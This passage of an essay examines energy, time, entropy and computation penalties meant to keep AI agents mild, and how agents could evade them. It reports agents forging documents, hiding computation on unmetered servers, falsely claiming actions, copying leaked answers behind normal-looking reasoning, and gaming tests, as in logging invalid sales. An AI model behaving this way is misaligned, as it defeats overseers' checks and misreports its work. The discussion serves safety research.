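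| 100(1 − e^(−0.05n)), with e here the constant 2.718… | about 124 | about 138 | about 262 |
| min(n, 9), counting only sound paperclips | 10 | 10 | 12 |

For the curve in the third row, every halving of the cost adds the same number of paperclips, about 14. In the last row, the cap almost entirely determines how many paperclips are made, and the penalty only discourages spares. A thousandfold fall in the cost adds only two paperclips there.

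The logarithm and the levelling-off curve give similar results at λe = 0.01, but their results differ by a factor of nearly 400 at the lowest value of λe. Someone who tested the two agents at today's efficiency might not be able to tell them apart. The difference would matter only once the agent or its suppliers had become much more efficient.

It is unclear whether designers could choose the curve's shape. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to have the levelling-off curve, though for a different reason. An AI that values its wealth in this way would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, and would prefer a likely, modest payment to a less likely takeover. The article concedes that present methods of shaping an AI's preferences are too blunt to hit a precise target, but argues that a loose approximation is good enough for making deals with AIs.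 It is less clear that a loose approximation would be good enough here, because the curve's behaviour matters at scales far beyond anything in training.

The shape of the cost matters too, and experiments on people and animals have compared several. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* sets out three standard formulas for how effort reduces the value of a reward R:

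- linear, R − kE, which is Garcia's proposal with k in place of λ
- parabolic, R − kE²
- hyperbolic, R/(1 + kE)

Suppose an agent values n paperclips at n and needs 1 MJ for each. With the parabolic cost and k = 0.005, its score n − 0.005n² peaks at 100 paperclips, so it stops there even though the value of the paperclips keeps rising. If the energy per paperclip halves, it stops at 400. With the hyperbolic cost, the score n/(1 + kn) always rises with n, so the agent never stops.

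An agent can easily avoid most of a parabolic penalty by splitting its work into smaller goals. If it treats 100 paperclips as 100 separate goals, the total penalty is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, instead of 0.005 × 100² = 50 for a single goal. The linear penalty comes to the same total however the agent divides up its work.

The evidence is mixed on which formula describes the choices of people and other animals. Parabolic penalties have tended to fit best when people squeeze a hand grip for rewards. *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort* describes an experiment that measured effort in joules by analysing the gas people breathed out as they moved. Subtracting a penalty from the reward described the choices of 17 of the 20 participants better than the hyperbolic formula did. In *Worth the work?*, Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz (2023) found that a subtracted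 penalty also predicted the choices of two macaques better than the alternatives they tried, but that the penalty for a given effort depended on how much effort the monkeys had experienced before. A designer would not want to copy this dependence, because λ would then change with the agent's past effort.

### Effort and impact

Garcia was partly replying to Thomas Kwa, who had pointed out that research on minimising an AI's impact already existed. Garcia said Henage seemed to want to limit how much effort an AI puts in, which is closer to limiting its impact on its own energy reserves than on other agents or the environment. He added that these two kinds of impact are very tightly linked.

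Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the impact version in a similar form:

U = u − μR

Here u is the utility from the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ (mu) sets the weight of the penalty. R has no upper limit, but they want u to be bounded, with a value near its maximum that is not too hard to reach. If u were unbounded, the AI could accept an enormous R in exchange for an even larger u.

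The energy penalty's best guarantee also requires V to be bounded. If V can never exceed V_max and doing nothing scores 0, the agent will never choose a goal that it expects to need more energy than V_max/λ. With V_max = 100 and λ = 0.05 per MJ, the limit is 2,000 MJ, whatever the goal and however clever the agent.

R is much harder to measure than energy. To measure it, Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI runs with one in which it was never switched on. One of their methods tracks millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises the AI for changing the probabilities of their values. They have to leave out the AI's own electricity consumption, because it would directly reveal whether the AI was on. An effort penalty covers that consumption, so a designer could use both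 penalties without penalising the same thing twice.

An action can also use a lot of energy and change almost nothing, such as pumping water up to a tank and letting it run back down. The opposite case, an action that needs little energy but changes a great deal, is more dangerous under an energy penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein are pessimistic about choosing μ. Designers could begin with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and then reduce it gradually. But the AI might still do nothing after a million reductions, and the next one might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. There might also be no safe range. If people report and discuss the fact that the AI did something, this could affect economic policy or the future of AI development, so any useful act could count as a large impact.

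An energy penalty avoids this second problem, since answering a question takes the same energy whether or not the answer makes the news. Whether it also avoids the sudden jump depends on the shape of V. With V = 0.008n, the agent in the table goes from making no paperclips to making as many as possible when λe falls below 0.008, while the agent with the logarithmic V increases its output gradually.

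Both penalties leave the agent maximising. Arbital warns that a low-impact AI would try as hard as possible to drive its impact down to zero, and that this pressure tends to break a measure with even a subtle flaw. An agent penalised for using energy would search just as hard for ways to use as little as possible. Some of these would be harmless, but it might also skip a safety check to save power.

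### Charging for hours

Henage's own suggestion penalised work by the hour. Half of the AI's utility would depend on staying below some threshold of work in the first hour, half of the remainder on doing so in the second, and so on. This leaves nothing for the task, because the hourly shares (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on) add up to 1. The designer therefore has to end the series at some point, after which the AI has no reason left to limit its work. The task gets 1/256 of the utility, or about 0.4%, if the series ends after eight hours, and less than one part in 16 million if it ends after a day.

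Henage also wrote that half the utility would depend on the next hour "at any given time", which suggests a different reading. Suppose the AI's utility is reset every hour, so that half always depends on idling for the next hour and half on the task. If the AI works now, it gives up the half it was sure to get and gains at most the other half. It does better to idle now and leave the task for later. An hour later it faces the same choice, so it always plans to do the task and never starts.

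A threshold has a further weakness that a penalty on each joule does not. Once an AI crosses the threshold, working harder adds no penalty, so it would do well to squeeze ten hours of work into one. Work below the threshold isn't penalised at all, so the AI could continue at that level for a century.

Linda Linsefors proposed a simpler penalty on time in January 2019, in a post that Arbital lists under mild optimisation. The agent's utility U depends on the state of the world at a single moment T, which the agent chooses. It maximises U(T) − λT, where λ is the penalty per unit of time. Because U is bounded, the agent never takes longer than (U_max − U_min)/λ, the time at which the penalty equals the largest possible gain in utility. If U runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.01 per hour, for instance, the limit is 100 hours.

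Why not just set a deadline? The designer doesn't know in advance when further work will stop paying off, and the agent can work this out as it goes. Linsefors also preferred real time to a count of computing steps, because real time covers both thinking and acting. That makes it harder to save on one by doing more of the other. (The agent could still build a powerful successor and stop its own clock, which is a problem of delegation.)

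The proposal leaves open what the agent does after T. If the agent is unsure whether T has passed, it may go on acting as if T were still to come, because only in that case can its actions affect its utility. Linsefors suggested rewarding the agent for being off at T, but could not find a good definition of "off" that didn't rely on human judgement.

Time and energy penalties favour different plans. Suppose an agent can choose between a plan that takes ten hours and uses 1 MJ and one that takes an hour and uses 1,000 MJ. An agent penalised only for time would choose the faster plan, while one penalised only for energy would choose the slower plan and would also accept a plan that takes fifty years. Penalising both rules out some of the worst plans of each kind, but the designer then has to set the size of a second penalty.

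Another commenter on *Laziness in AI* suggested giving an AI a strong preference for quick results, so that it would not plot for the long term and any betrayal would come too early to succeed. This is discounting, and as the simulated pedestrians show, an agent that barely values the future will also neglect honest work that takes effort now and brings benefits later.

### The case for an energy price

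The best argument for Garcia's proposal is that it can prevent a disaster that nobody foresaw. In the smiles example, the AI wrongly values wired faces at 100 and friendly words at only 60, but at λ = 0.05 it still speaks the friendly words because wiring faces needs far more energy. The designer did not need to know that wiring was possible or write a rule against it.

Large projects, such as factories, mines, data centres and rockets, usually need a lot of energy. A joule is also the same physical quantity in every project, so the designer can define the penalty without first settling what people value. If V is bounded, the penalty also limits how much energy the agent will plan to use, which a satisficing threshold does not do.

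The robot experiments support the basic mechanism. With moderate penalties, the robots used much less energy and did their tasks nearly as well. But they had only a few joints to control, and they couldn't invent more energy-efficient technology or take on new projects, so we can't infer much from these results about how well a penalty would restrain a much more capable agent. Garcia claimed only that laziness might be a helpful tool. He wrote that it came nowhere close to solving alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want) and probably would not offer guarantees. The penalty protects people only if the harmful goal takes more energy than the alternatives, and it has to rise as energy-saving technology improves.

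## Why a low-energy goal can still do great harm

Garcia's smiles example came out well because wiring up a face takes more energy than saying a friendly word. But many harmful acts take hardly any energy. Signing an order to demolish a village takes roughly a joule, about the same as signing a birthday card, and sending a false report of a fire takes as much energy as sending a true one.

In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) measured how much energy AI agents used on thousands of small tasks. An agent built on Qwen3 30B, a language model small enough to run on a single machine, used an average of about 2,900 joules (0.003 MJ) to write a technical blog post. Warming 150 litres of bath water by 25°C takes nearly 16 MJ, about as much as writing 5,500 of those posts. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes at least 31,000 MJ, even in a perfect smelter, because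 breaking up the metal's oxide requires that much energy.

At λ = 0.05 per MJ, the rate in the smiles example, the penalty is about 0.8 for the bath and 1,550 for the aluminium. For the blog post it is less than 0.0002, and it would be no higher even if the post started a run on a bank.

Even for a single task, energy use is a poor measure of effect. Qwen3 30B used 16 joules to answer a geography question correctly in one call to the model. When it worked as an agent and planned its steps first, it used 840 joules to answer the same question correctly.

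### When something else supplies the energy

*Cognitive Work and AI Safety* uses the example of a boulder perched on a hillside. The danger comes from the arrangement of the atoms, which puts the boulder in a position to do work. If the boulder weighs a tonne and sits 100 metres up, and a push of 100 joules sets it rolling, it releases nearly a million joules on the way down. A penalty on the push therefore covers about a ten-thousandth of the energy involved.

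In much of human society, a small action can have large effects. A general's order sets thousands of soldiers moving, and they use their own food and fuel. A rumour spreads because other people repeat it. An agent could delete a hospital's records using almost no energy, and the harm would keep growing after the agent had stopped.

Suppose the AI that values smiles thinks of a third option, forging a government order that makes smiling in public compulsory. It values the result at 90 and needs 0.003 MJ to write the order. The forgery scores higher than wired faces whenever λ is above about 0.01, and higher than friendly words at every λ. Raising the penalty doesn't help. At λ = 60, where friendly words score zero, the forgery still scores 89.8.

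An energy penalty can also make an agent forge a document when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose an agent runs a foundry where a tonne of aluminium parts has failed inspection. It could melt the parts down and recast them, which it values at 60 and which takes 1,000 MJ. Or it could issue a false certificate, which takes almost no energy but which it values at only 40 because it somewhat dislikes lying. Without a penalty, it recasts the parts. Once the penalty per MJ, λ, is above about 0.02, it issues the certificate. At λ = 0.05, recasting scores 10 and lying scores 40.

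An energy penalty can discourage overreach in which the agent does heavy physical work itself. It also discourages harm from waste heat quite directly. If an agent's machines gave off 1% as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, the planet would warm by about 0.7°C. That would take more than 80 times the energy that humanity now uses, and the penalty would take effect long before then. But it can't discourage deception, theft by computer, sabotage or the misuse of authority, because those acts take little energy or use somebody else's.

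Physical limits seem to have protected people from anyone acting alone, since no single person can turn enough energy into action to destroy everything. Keeping an AI's energy use at a human level might limit the danger from an AI acting alone in the same way. But the people who have done the most harm in history did very little of it with their own muscles. The harm they did depended on how much energy they could command, and a penalty covers that only if it counts the energy other people use as a result of the agent's acts.

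### Penalising extra entropy

In a talk on AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an agent whose utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. He describes the flaws of an impact measure that treats the state of the world as a point in space and penalises the agent for how far it moves that point. Arbital's *Low impact* says such measures aim to produce an agent that fills the cauldron with a minimum footprint.

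Someone who had watched the talk asked online whether a more physical penalty would work better, one on the additional energy consumed or entropy created because of the agent's actions. Entropy measures how far energy has spread out and become useless for doing work, so burning fuel creates it, and so does a cup of tea cooling. The questioner reasoned that highly destructive acts typically use a lot of energy. This penalty is broader than Garcia's because it also covers energy that the agent causes others to use.

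A reply raised two objections, one "funny-but-interesting" and one "more fatal". The first is that a penalty strong enough to stop the AI from doing bad things would also stop it from doing anything else, except rushing to turn off the stars, because stars create so much entropy that everything else is negligible. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³, so dimming the Sun by one billionth would save about 19,000 times as much energy as humanity uses. An agent that couldn't reach the Sun could start by shutting down power stations.

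The obvious answer is to penalise increases only:

penalty = λ × max(0, S(act) − S(nothing))

Here S(act) is the entropy created if the agent carries out its plan, and S(nothing) is the entropy created if it does nothing. Turning off a star makes S(act) − S(nothing) negative, so the penalty is zero and the agent earns no bonus. This answer works and was anticipated in the reply, but someone then has to define S(nothing).

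The more serious objection is that many policies could completely rearrange the world without adding much entropy. For example, sunlight that falls on a desert turns into heat. If an agent covers the desert with solar panels and runs factories on the electricity, nearly all of the same energy still turns into heat, just a little later. Apart from any change in how much light the ground reflects, the agent has added almost no entropy. By capturing 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, it could have more than 80 times humanity's present energy supply with almost no penalty. A penalty on energy consumption would work better here, because it would apply to every joule the factories used.

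The agent could also offset the entropy it adds. If it shuts down a heated swimming pool that would have created as much entropy as its project does, the difference in the formula is zero. One could deny it credit for such savings by adding up only the processes that it increases. The reply considers a similar patch, which separates what is the agent's fault from what would have happened anyway, and predicts that such patches will keep breaking. It argues more generally that you should not build an AI that searches for the vulnerabilities you forgot to patch.

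The best defence of the idea is in *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*, a short online proposal. The Strawberry Problem is how to get a very capable AI to make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level without doing anything disruptive. The proposal requires the entropy produced per second in the local region to stay within some margin δ of what it would be if the AI did not act. It conjectures that useful tasks require producing far less entropy than an existential disaster would.

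The margin limits decreases as well as increases, so it would rule out turning off stars or power stations, as well as plans that need vast amounts of machinery. But suppose the region is the whole planet and δ corresponds to 1 megawatt, which is modest for a data centre. The average person uses about 2,400 watts around the clock, counting industry and transport, so about 400 people could disappear without taking the total outside the margin. The conjecture is only about existential disasters, and the margin is better at preventing those, since stopping or doubling the world's industry would exceed it many times over. But it would not stop an agent that took control of governments and left the factories running.

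Making the region smaller lets a designer use a tighter margin. If the region is one laboratory, even a small unexpected machine will be detectable. But the effects of a forged letter occur outside the laboratory, where they don't count toward the limit. The limit is also on a rate, so an agent that acts slowly enough could stay below it for a century.

### What would have happened otherwise

Both the one-sided penalty and the margin compare the world with one in which the agent does nothing, but it isn't obvious which world that is. An agent is a program, and given the same inputs it will usually produce the same action. Asking what would happen if it did nothing therefore means asking what would happen if the program produced an output that it doesn't produce. According to the reply about the stars, this kind of question is unsolved, and any solution probably involves subjective choices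 that have to match people's own.

Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the logical part of the problem by sending the AI's activation signal through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Their comparison world, where the AI stays off, is then a real possibility, so the AI can make the comparison using ordinary conditional probabilities.

The subjective part remains. They point out that people who found the AI hadn't started would probably try again, so the comparison world would soon contain the same AI. They suggest adapting other techniques to make the AI ignore this. Competitors create a similar problem. If another company's AI would have built an enormous data centre anyway, this agent can build it without adding to the total.

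The comparison can also start at different times. Suppose a medical agent saves a patient, who then lives another thirty years. At 2,400 watts, she will use about 2.3 million MJ. If the agent compares the present with a world in which it never acted, all of that energy counts as extra, because in that world she is dead. The agent could reduce its penalty by letting her die once it had credit for the cure.

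Comparing with a world in which the agent stops acting *now* removes this incentive, because the patient is alive in both worlds. But it can also miss energy use that the agent has already set in motion. If the agent lights a furnace at noon, set to burn for a week, then a minute later the furnace would keep burning even if the agent stopped acting. To count that fuel, the penalty has to include the whole week's supply when the agent lights the furnace. It then also has to include thirty years of the patient's energy use when the agent treats her. At λ = 0.05 that is a penalty of over 100,000, so an agent whose values only go up to 100 would never treat her.

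Chaos is less of a problem than one might expect. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that tips a very close election by giving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. They argue that this should not count as high impact, because many other small things could have tipped the election. If the penalty uses the AI's *expected* energy or entropy in each world, effects that the AI can't predict mostly cancel out. The strawberry proposal similarly needs only a reasonably accurate approximation of the world without the AI's action. I think this works for accidents, but a more capable AI can predict more of its effects and will have to count them.

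### Where to put the meter

A designer also has to decide which energy use counts. The narrowest boundary includes only the agent's own hardware. A wider one adds everything the agent directly operates, such as a robot arm or a smelter. The widest includes every change in energy use that results from the agent's actions, compared with doing nothing. The table gives rough figures in megajoules, assuming that the agent's own hardware uses 0.003 MJ in each case.

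| What the agent does | Its own hardware | Everything it operates | Everything that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a blog post that nobody acts on | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Smelts a tonne of aluminium in a plant it runs | 0.003 | 31,000 | 31,000 or more |
| Orders the same tonne by email | 0.003 | 0.003 | 31,000 or more |
| Sends a diagnosis that gives a patient thirty more years | 0.003 | 0.003 | about 2.3 million |
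| Forges an order that closes an aluminium plant | 0.003 | 0.003 | below zero |

If the penalty counts only the energy used by the agent's hardware, all five acts score about the same. If it counts the energy used by everything the agent operates, it penalizes the smelting, but the agent can avoid the penalty by placing an order with someone else. If it counts all the energy use that follows from an act, outsourcing no longer avoids the penalty, but the diagnosis scores far worse than the smelting and the forgery counts as a saving.

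With the widest boundary, an energy penalty also loses its main advantage, which is that people can measure joules. No instrument can measure the energy that a letter will cause people to use over the next thirty years, so the agent has to predict it. The penalty then depends on the agent's own model of the world, just as an impact measure does.

Measuring the hardware alone is hard enough. Panigrahy and colleagues ran 11,621 goals with eight models, on three kinds of machine and one remote service. They read each machine's energy counters just before the agent's first call to a model and again when it returned its final answer. From the difference they subtracted what the machine would have used while idle, which was 17.7 watts on one of them. (This is a do-nothing baseline that works, because anyone can leave a machine idle and measure it.)

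Energy per successful goal is the total energy used on a set of goals, including every attempt, divided by the number of goals that ended in a correct result. In one case an agent failed twice and finished on its third try, using about 487 joules in total but only 159 on the last attempt. On a test of using software tools, Mistral Small 24B used 3,458 joules per goal and succeeded on 76% of the goals, which comes to 4,546 joules per successful goal.

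The choice of boundary greatly changed the measured energy. On the machine that idled at 17.7 watts, the language model ran in a separate server program, so a meter on the agent's own process measured only 4.7% to 6.1% of the energy. A penalty based on that meter would be 16 to 21 times weaker than the designer intended.

Renting a model from another company hides even more of the energy use. On the same type of machine, the measured energy for answering a factual question was about 212 joules with TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). With Llama 3.3, which has seventy billion, it was 4.2 joules, because that model ran on a remote service whose energy use the researchers could not measure. An agent that learned to keep its measured energy use low would rent the bigger model.

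### Saving energy by not doing the job

An agent can also save energy by achieving nothing, as the simulated pedestrians did when they learned to stand still. Panigrahy and colleagues did not train their models to save energy, but their results show which models an energy penalty might favour. When they ranked three models by energy used per goal, whether or not the answer was right, TinyLlama used the least in eight of the twelve rankings that included it. When they counted only successful goals, it still used the least in two.

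More worryingly, a model called Granite 8B solved none of its goals on the test of software tools, although it finished every one and used less energy per goal than two of its three competitors. The researchers checked six of its attempts by hand and found that Granite had either written out its commands as text without running them or claimed to have taken an action it had not taken. This resembles the foundry's false certificate on a small scale, although nothing suggests that Granite did it to save energy.

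Rewarding only success removes the advantage, provided the check for success is sound. The test that caught Granite looked at the final state of the software, while a check that relied on the agent's own report would have passed it.

These results also offer some support for energy penalties. In all 41 comparisons where both methods succeeded at least ten times, working as an agent used between 1.84 and 51 times as much energy per successful goal as a single call to the model. A penalty would discourage that extra work on easy questions. On a calculation that the models usually got wrong by themselves, using a calculator took less energy per success, so a penalty would rightly favour the tool.

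Panigrahy and colleagues list three ways to improve their figures without improving the system. These are choosing easier goals, stopping early and reducing what the meter covers. Choosing easier goals is cheating in a benchmark, but it is more or less what Garcia wanted from a lazy AI. Stopping early can be harmless, but it can also leave a patient half treated. Reducing what the meter covers has no such upside, since an agent that moved its model from a metered machine to an unmetered server could cut its measured energy by about 95% while doing exactly the same things.

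## Penalising the computation an agent spends on planning

In the comment on *Laziness in AI* that proposed counting joules, Garcia suggested that an AI might instead minimise the computation it needs for planning. It would prefer a simple plan that it can work out quickly to one that takes hours of search. He thought people would find the simpler plan easier to understand and react to.

Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) extends the idea to the agent's own thinking. A real agent runs on a chip that is part of the world it acts on, and Kinniment calls such an agent *embedded*. Its utility function can therefore cover its own thinking as well as things like paperclips. Simple models of choice instead assume that thinking uses no resources, so the agent compares every option before acting.

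Designers could subtract a penalty from the agent's utility for the computation it uses to choose a plan. A maximiser would then stop looking once the likely improvement from considering another plan is smaller than the added penalty, so it would no longer search for the most extreme plan.

Animals face the same trade-off because brains use energy. Kinniment cites an experiment in which people traded mental effort against physical pain. Some neural networks are already trained with a penalty on computation. A design by Alex Graves penalises the time the network takes, and one of the network's outputs sets the probability that it keeps computing.

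### When to stop drawing tickets

Kinniment's example is a slot machine that prints tickets. Each ticket costs c and carries a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many tickets as she likes but can cash in only the highest, so she has to decide when to stop buying.

Let x be her best ticket so far. The next one beats it with probability 1 − x. If it does, it lands on average halfway between x and 1, which is an improvement of (1 − x)/2. One more ticket therefore gains, on average,

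(1 − x) × (1 − x)/2 = (1 − x)²/2

She should stop once this is no more than c, which happens when

x ≥ 1 − √(2c)

She needs to look only one ticket ahead, because her best ticket never gets worse. If another ticket isn't worth its price now, it won't be worth it later either.

If each ticket costs c = 0.02, she stops at the first one worth at least 0.8. One ticket in five is that good, so she buys five on average and spends 0.1. The ticket she cashes in is worth 0.9 on average, leaving her with 0.8. At c = 0.005, she stops at the first ticket worth at least 0.9 and buys about ten on average. If c is above 0.5, she shouldn't buy any.

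The same reasoning applies if the tickets are plans and c is the penalty for the computation needed to think of a plan and evaluate it. The agent takes the first plan above a threshold, as a sequential satisficer does, although nobody gave it a threshold. Simon's house seller could calculate the best threshold in much the same way, but the seller has to take the costs as given, whereas a designer can choose c.

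The agent examines 1/√(2c) plans on average, so reducing the penalty c by a factor of 100 makes it examine only ten times as many, which is fairly reassuring. As with the energy penalty, though, the scale of the values matters. If plans are worth up to 100 instead of 1, a penalty of 0.02 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.0002 on the original scale, and the agent examines an average of 50 plans instead of five.

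Without an upper limit on value, the penalty can fail completely. Suppose that one plan in a million is worth a million. Examining a plan therefore gains the agent about 1 on average, fifty times the penalty for examining it. The agent keeps searching until it finds such a plan, after about a million attempts and a total penalty of 20,000. A penalty on computation, like a penalty on energy use, works much better if the designer also caps the utility.

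Kinniment's agent also draws its plans at random and knows how their values are distributed. A capable planner doesn't draw at random, and it might think of an extreme plan first, like the satisficer that started with the supplier's factory. The penalty limits how long an agent searches but not how much it can achieve with a short search, which probably increases with capability.

The same reasoning can lead an agent to switch itself off. Kinniment imagines an agent with a fixed period to solve a series of increasingly difficult puzzles, which can go back to check its answers. Once it is fairly sure of them, the penalty for more computation outweighs the benefit, so the agent does best to use as little as possible, perhaps by shutting down. If the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, the agent gives up as soon as it realises this.

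### A penalty that partly protects itself

Kinniment doesn't expect anyone to specify the penalty properly. For example, an agent could avoid a penalty on its own computation by moving the computation elsewhere. She calls this an escape. Escapes would score extremely well, so an agent that searched thoroughly would choose one.

But the penalty still applies when the agent starts looking for a plan, so it settles for the first one that is good enough. If plenty of harmless plans are good enough, it will probably take one of those and never find a way to escape the penalty. Most safeguards have to withstand whatever search the agent directs at them, but this one also limits how much the agent searches.

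In the ticket model, suppose that two plans in every 10,000 are escapes, and that these are the two best. At c = 0.02, the agent accepts any plan in the top fifth, which is 2,000 plans, so the chance that it picks an escape is 2/2,000, or 0.1%.

| Cost per plan | Good enough at | Plans examined, on average | Chance of choosing an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.2% |
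| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 1% |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 10% |
| 0.00000002 | 0.9998 | 5,000 | 100% |

Kinniment also gives the main objection. The penalty makes the agent mild, so an agent that fully escapes it goes back to full maximisation at the next step. With a 0.1% chance of escape per step, the chance that the agent escapes within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that total below 1% would require a chance of about one in 100,000 per step.

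A commenter on *Laziness in AI* raised a similar worry about lazy agents in general. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being the next step in building a bomb, and the bomb takes ten steps, the agent will eventually finish it. That would take about 10,000 actions on average, while an escape may take only one action.

The chance of escape per step can also rise. Suppose that each escape hides 99% of the computation that the penalty was still catching. After the first, the effective cost falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, and the table gives a 1% chance of another escape at each step. After the second, the chance is 10%, and after the third it is 100%. The first escape takes 1,000 steps on average, the second 100, the third ten and the fourth one. Kinniment warned that transitions like this could be sharp and hard to anticipate. Someone who tested this agent for 100 steps would see only mild behaviour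 nine times out of ten.

She did not think a straightforward version would keep real agents reliably mild, though she felt weakly to moderately positive about the general direction. That seems about right to me. The self-protection works in the model, but only for a while, and how long depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

### Deciding and doing

The ticket model penalises only the search. A real meter would probably count all the computation an agent uses, including what it needs to carry out the plan, so the penalty would affect which plans the agent prefers as well as how hard it searches for them.

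Suppose an agent has to move a customer database. The result is worth 0.9 if the agent checks every record afterwards and 0.8 if it doesn't. If all the computation for the job were penalised, the penalty would be 0.2 with the checks and 0.05 without them. An agent penalised only for the computation it spends deciding what to do will do the checks. If the penalty applies to all the computation, checking scores 0.7 and not checking scores 0.75, so the agent skips the checks. A designer who raises the penalty to make the agent's search milder may therefore also get sloppier work.

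Kinniment suggests building systems in which carrying out a plan takes little computation, or about the same amount for every plan. That might suit an agent that decides which machine in a factory to start, but it works much less well for an agent that writes software, because most of that agent's work is thinking.

In a language model, planning is hard to separate from doing the task, even in principle. Many models now write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. A model may use this passage to do the task, as when it works through a sum, or to decide what to do, as when it considers whether to bend a rule. Both kinds of reasoning use tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and a penalty on length treats them the same.

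### What shorter reasoning does to accuracy

Developers shorten chains of thought mainly to save time and money, but their experiments are the closest thing to a test of Kinniment's idea. Some developers penalise length during reinforcement learning, some stop the reasoning at a fixed length, and some let users set the reasoning effort.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports results for a simple token penalty on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 for every token. After 50 training steps, the average response to a set of school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

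The model did what the formula rewards, although the paper presents this as a failure. Training raised its average score from about 0.15 (0.539 − 78.4 × 0.005) to about 0.21 (0.356 − 29.4 × 0.005). On a harder set of problems, the original model was right 15.3% of the time and used 97.3 tokens, for a score of about −0.33. An instant wrong answer would have scored nearly zero, so the formula rewards giving up on such problems, as Kinniment's agent does with puzzles that are too hard.

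*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the more usual formula, which subtracts the length penalty only from correct answers and gives every wrong answer zero. This removes the reward for giving up quickly. But the paper notes that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a gentler penalty on a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. The model answered each question eight times, and the penalty applied only to answers longer than the median, and only when all eight were correct. After 200 training steps, the median length of its reasoning on one set of science questions had fallen from 681 tokens to 230. The table shows the changes in its accuracy and in the score, from 0 to 4, that another language model gave its reasoning for being complete and easy to follow.

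| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Readability before | Readability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 50.4% | 44.3% | 3.79 | 3.48 |
| Broad academic knowledge | 78.6% | 75.5% | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Competition maths | 77.9% | 58.8% | 3.87 | 3.63 |

The model trained only on science questions, but its largest loss was on competition maths. Penalising thinking in one kind of task may therefore change how much an agent thinks in others.

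Some reasoning seems to be unnecessary. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a method that cut a small DeepSeek model's average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 with accuracy unchanged at 53.4%. A flat penalty on every step badly hurt the same model's performance on hard maths. The better penalties work by preserving the reasoning that helps with the task, which is good for users. But a model that overreaches to complete its task may need that same reasoning, so a penalty that doesn't reduce accuracy may do little to restrain it.

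### Cheaper shortcuts

Kinniment's argument works best if loopholes are rare and take a long search to find. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that exploiting a loophole is often easier than doing the task. They trained language models on maths problems that displayed the correct answer as the problem's ID number. The models learned to copy it while writing reasoning that looked normal.

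To catch this kind of cheating, Wang and colleagues cut the model's reasoning off at various points and made it answer immediately. A cheating model could earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, while an honest one needed nearly all of it. The length of the reasoning did not distinguish them. In a coding version, any program containing the word "else" passed the test, and one small model stopped reasoning altogether.

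Both views can be right, because finding a loophole can take more computation than using it. During training, a model tries a huge number of answers, and the training process reinforces those that score well. The search for a loophole can therefore happen during training, and the model can use the loophole later with hardly any computation.

A penalty on thinking makes such a shortcut more attractive, much as the energy penalty led the foundry's agent to forge a certificate. Suppose an honest solution takes 1,000 tokens and earns a reward of 1, while a shortcut takes 50 tokens and earns 0.7 on average because it sometimes fails. The shortcut scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.0003 per token, and the Llama experiment used a rate of 0.005.

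Wang and colleagues did not penalise length, so their results don't test this directly. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a system that proposes search queries, comes closer. It notes that a chain of thought may be short because the user's intention was obvious, or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input. A plain length penalty rewards the model in both cases. With a fixed penalty, the model answered directly for a time, with little visible reasoning, but this behaviour was unstable, and with more training the queries lost their connection to the input.

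Models have also gamed the penalty. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which models under a word-count penalty learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the counter presumably counted very few words. This is a small escape in Kinniment's sense, since the penalty falls while the thinking continues.

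Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, varied the effort setting instead. They built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. In one, a sales assistant just short of its quota could log a sale that didn't count. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and could make up the missing article's summary because the automated check covered only the format.

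They compared low and high effort in six models, mostly from 2025. For three of these, low meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high meant 16,000. All six gamed the score somewhat more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of the six. This weakly supports Kinniment.

The researchers could also turn reasoning off for two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Both gamed the score at least as often without reasoning as at any other setting. One explanation is that models take some shortcuts without reasoning, and a little reasoning suppresses these, while other shortcuts take a lot of reasoning to find or justify. The pattern also varied between situations. With more reasoning effort, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more.

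### Whether people can still follow the reasoning

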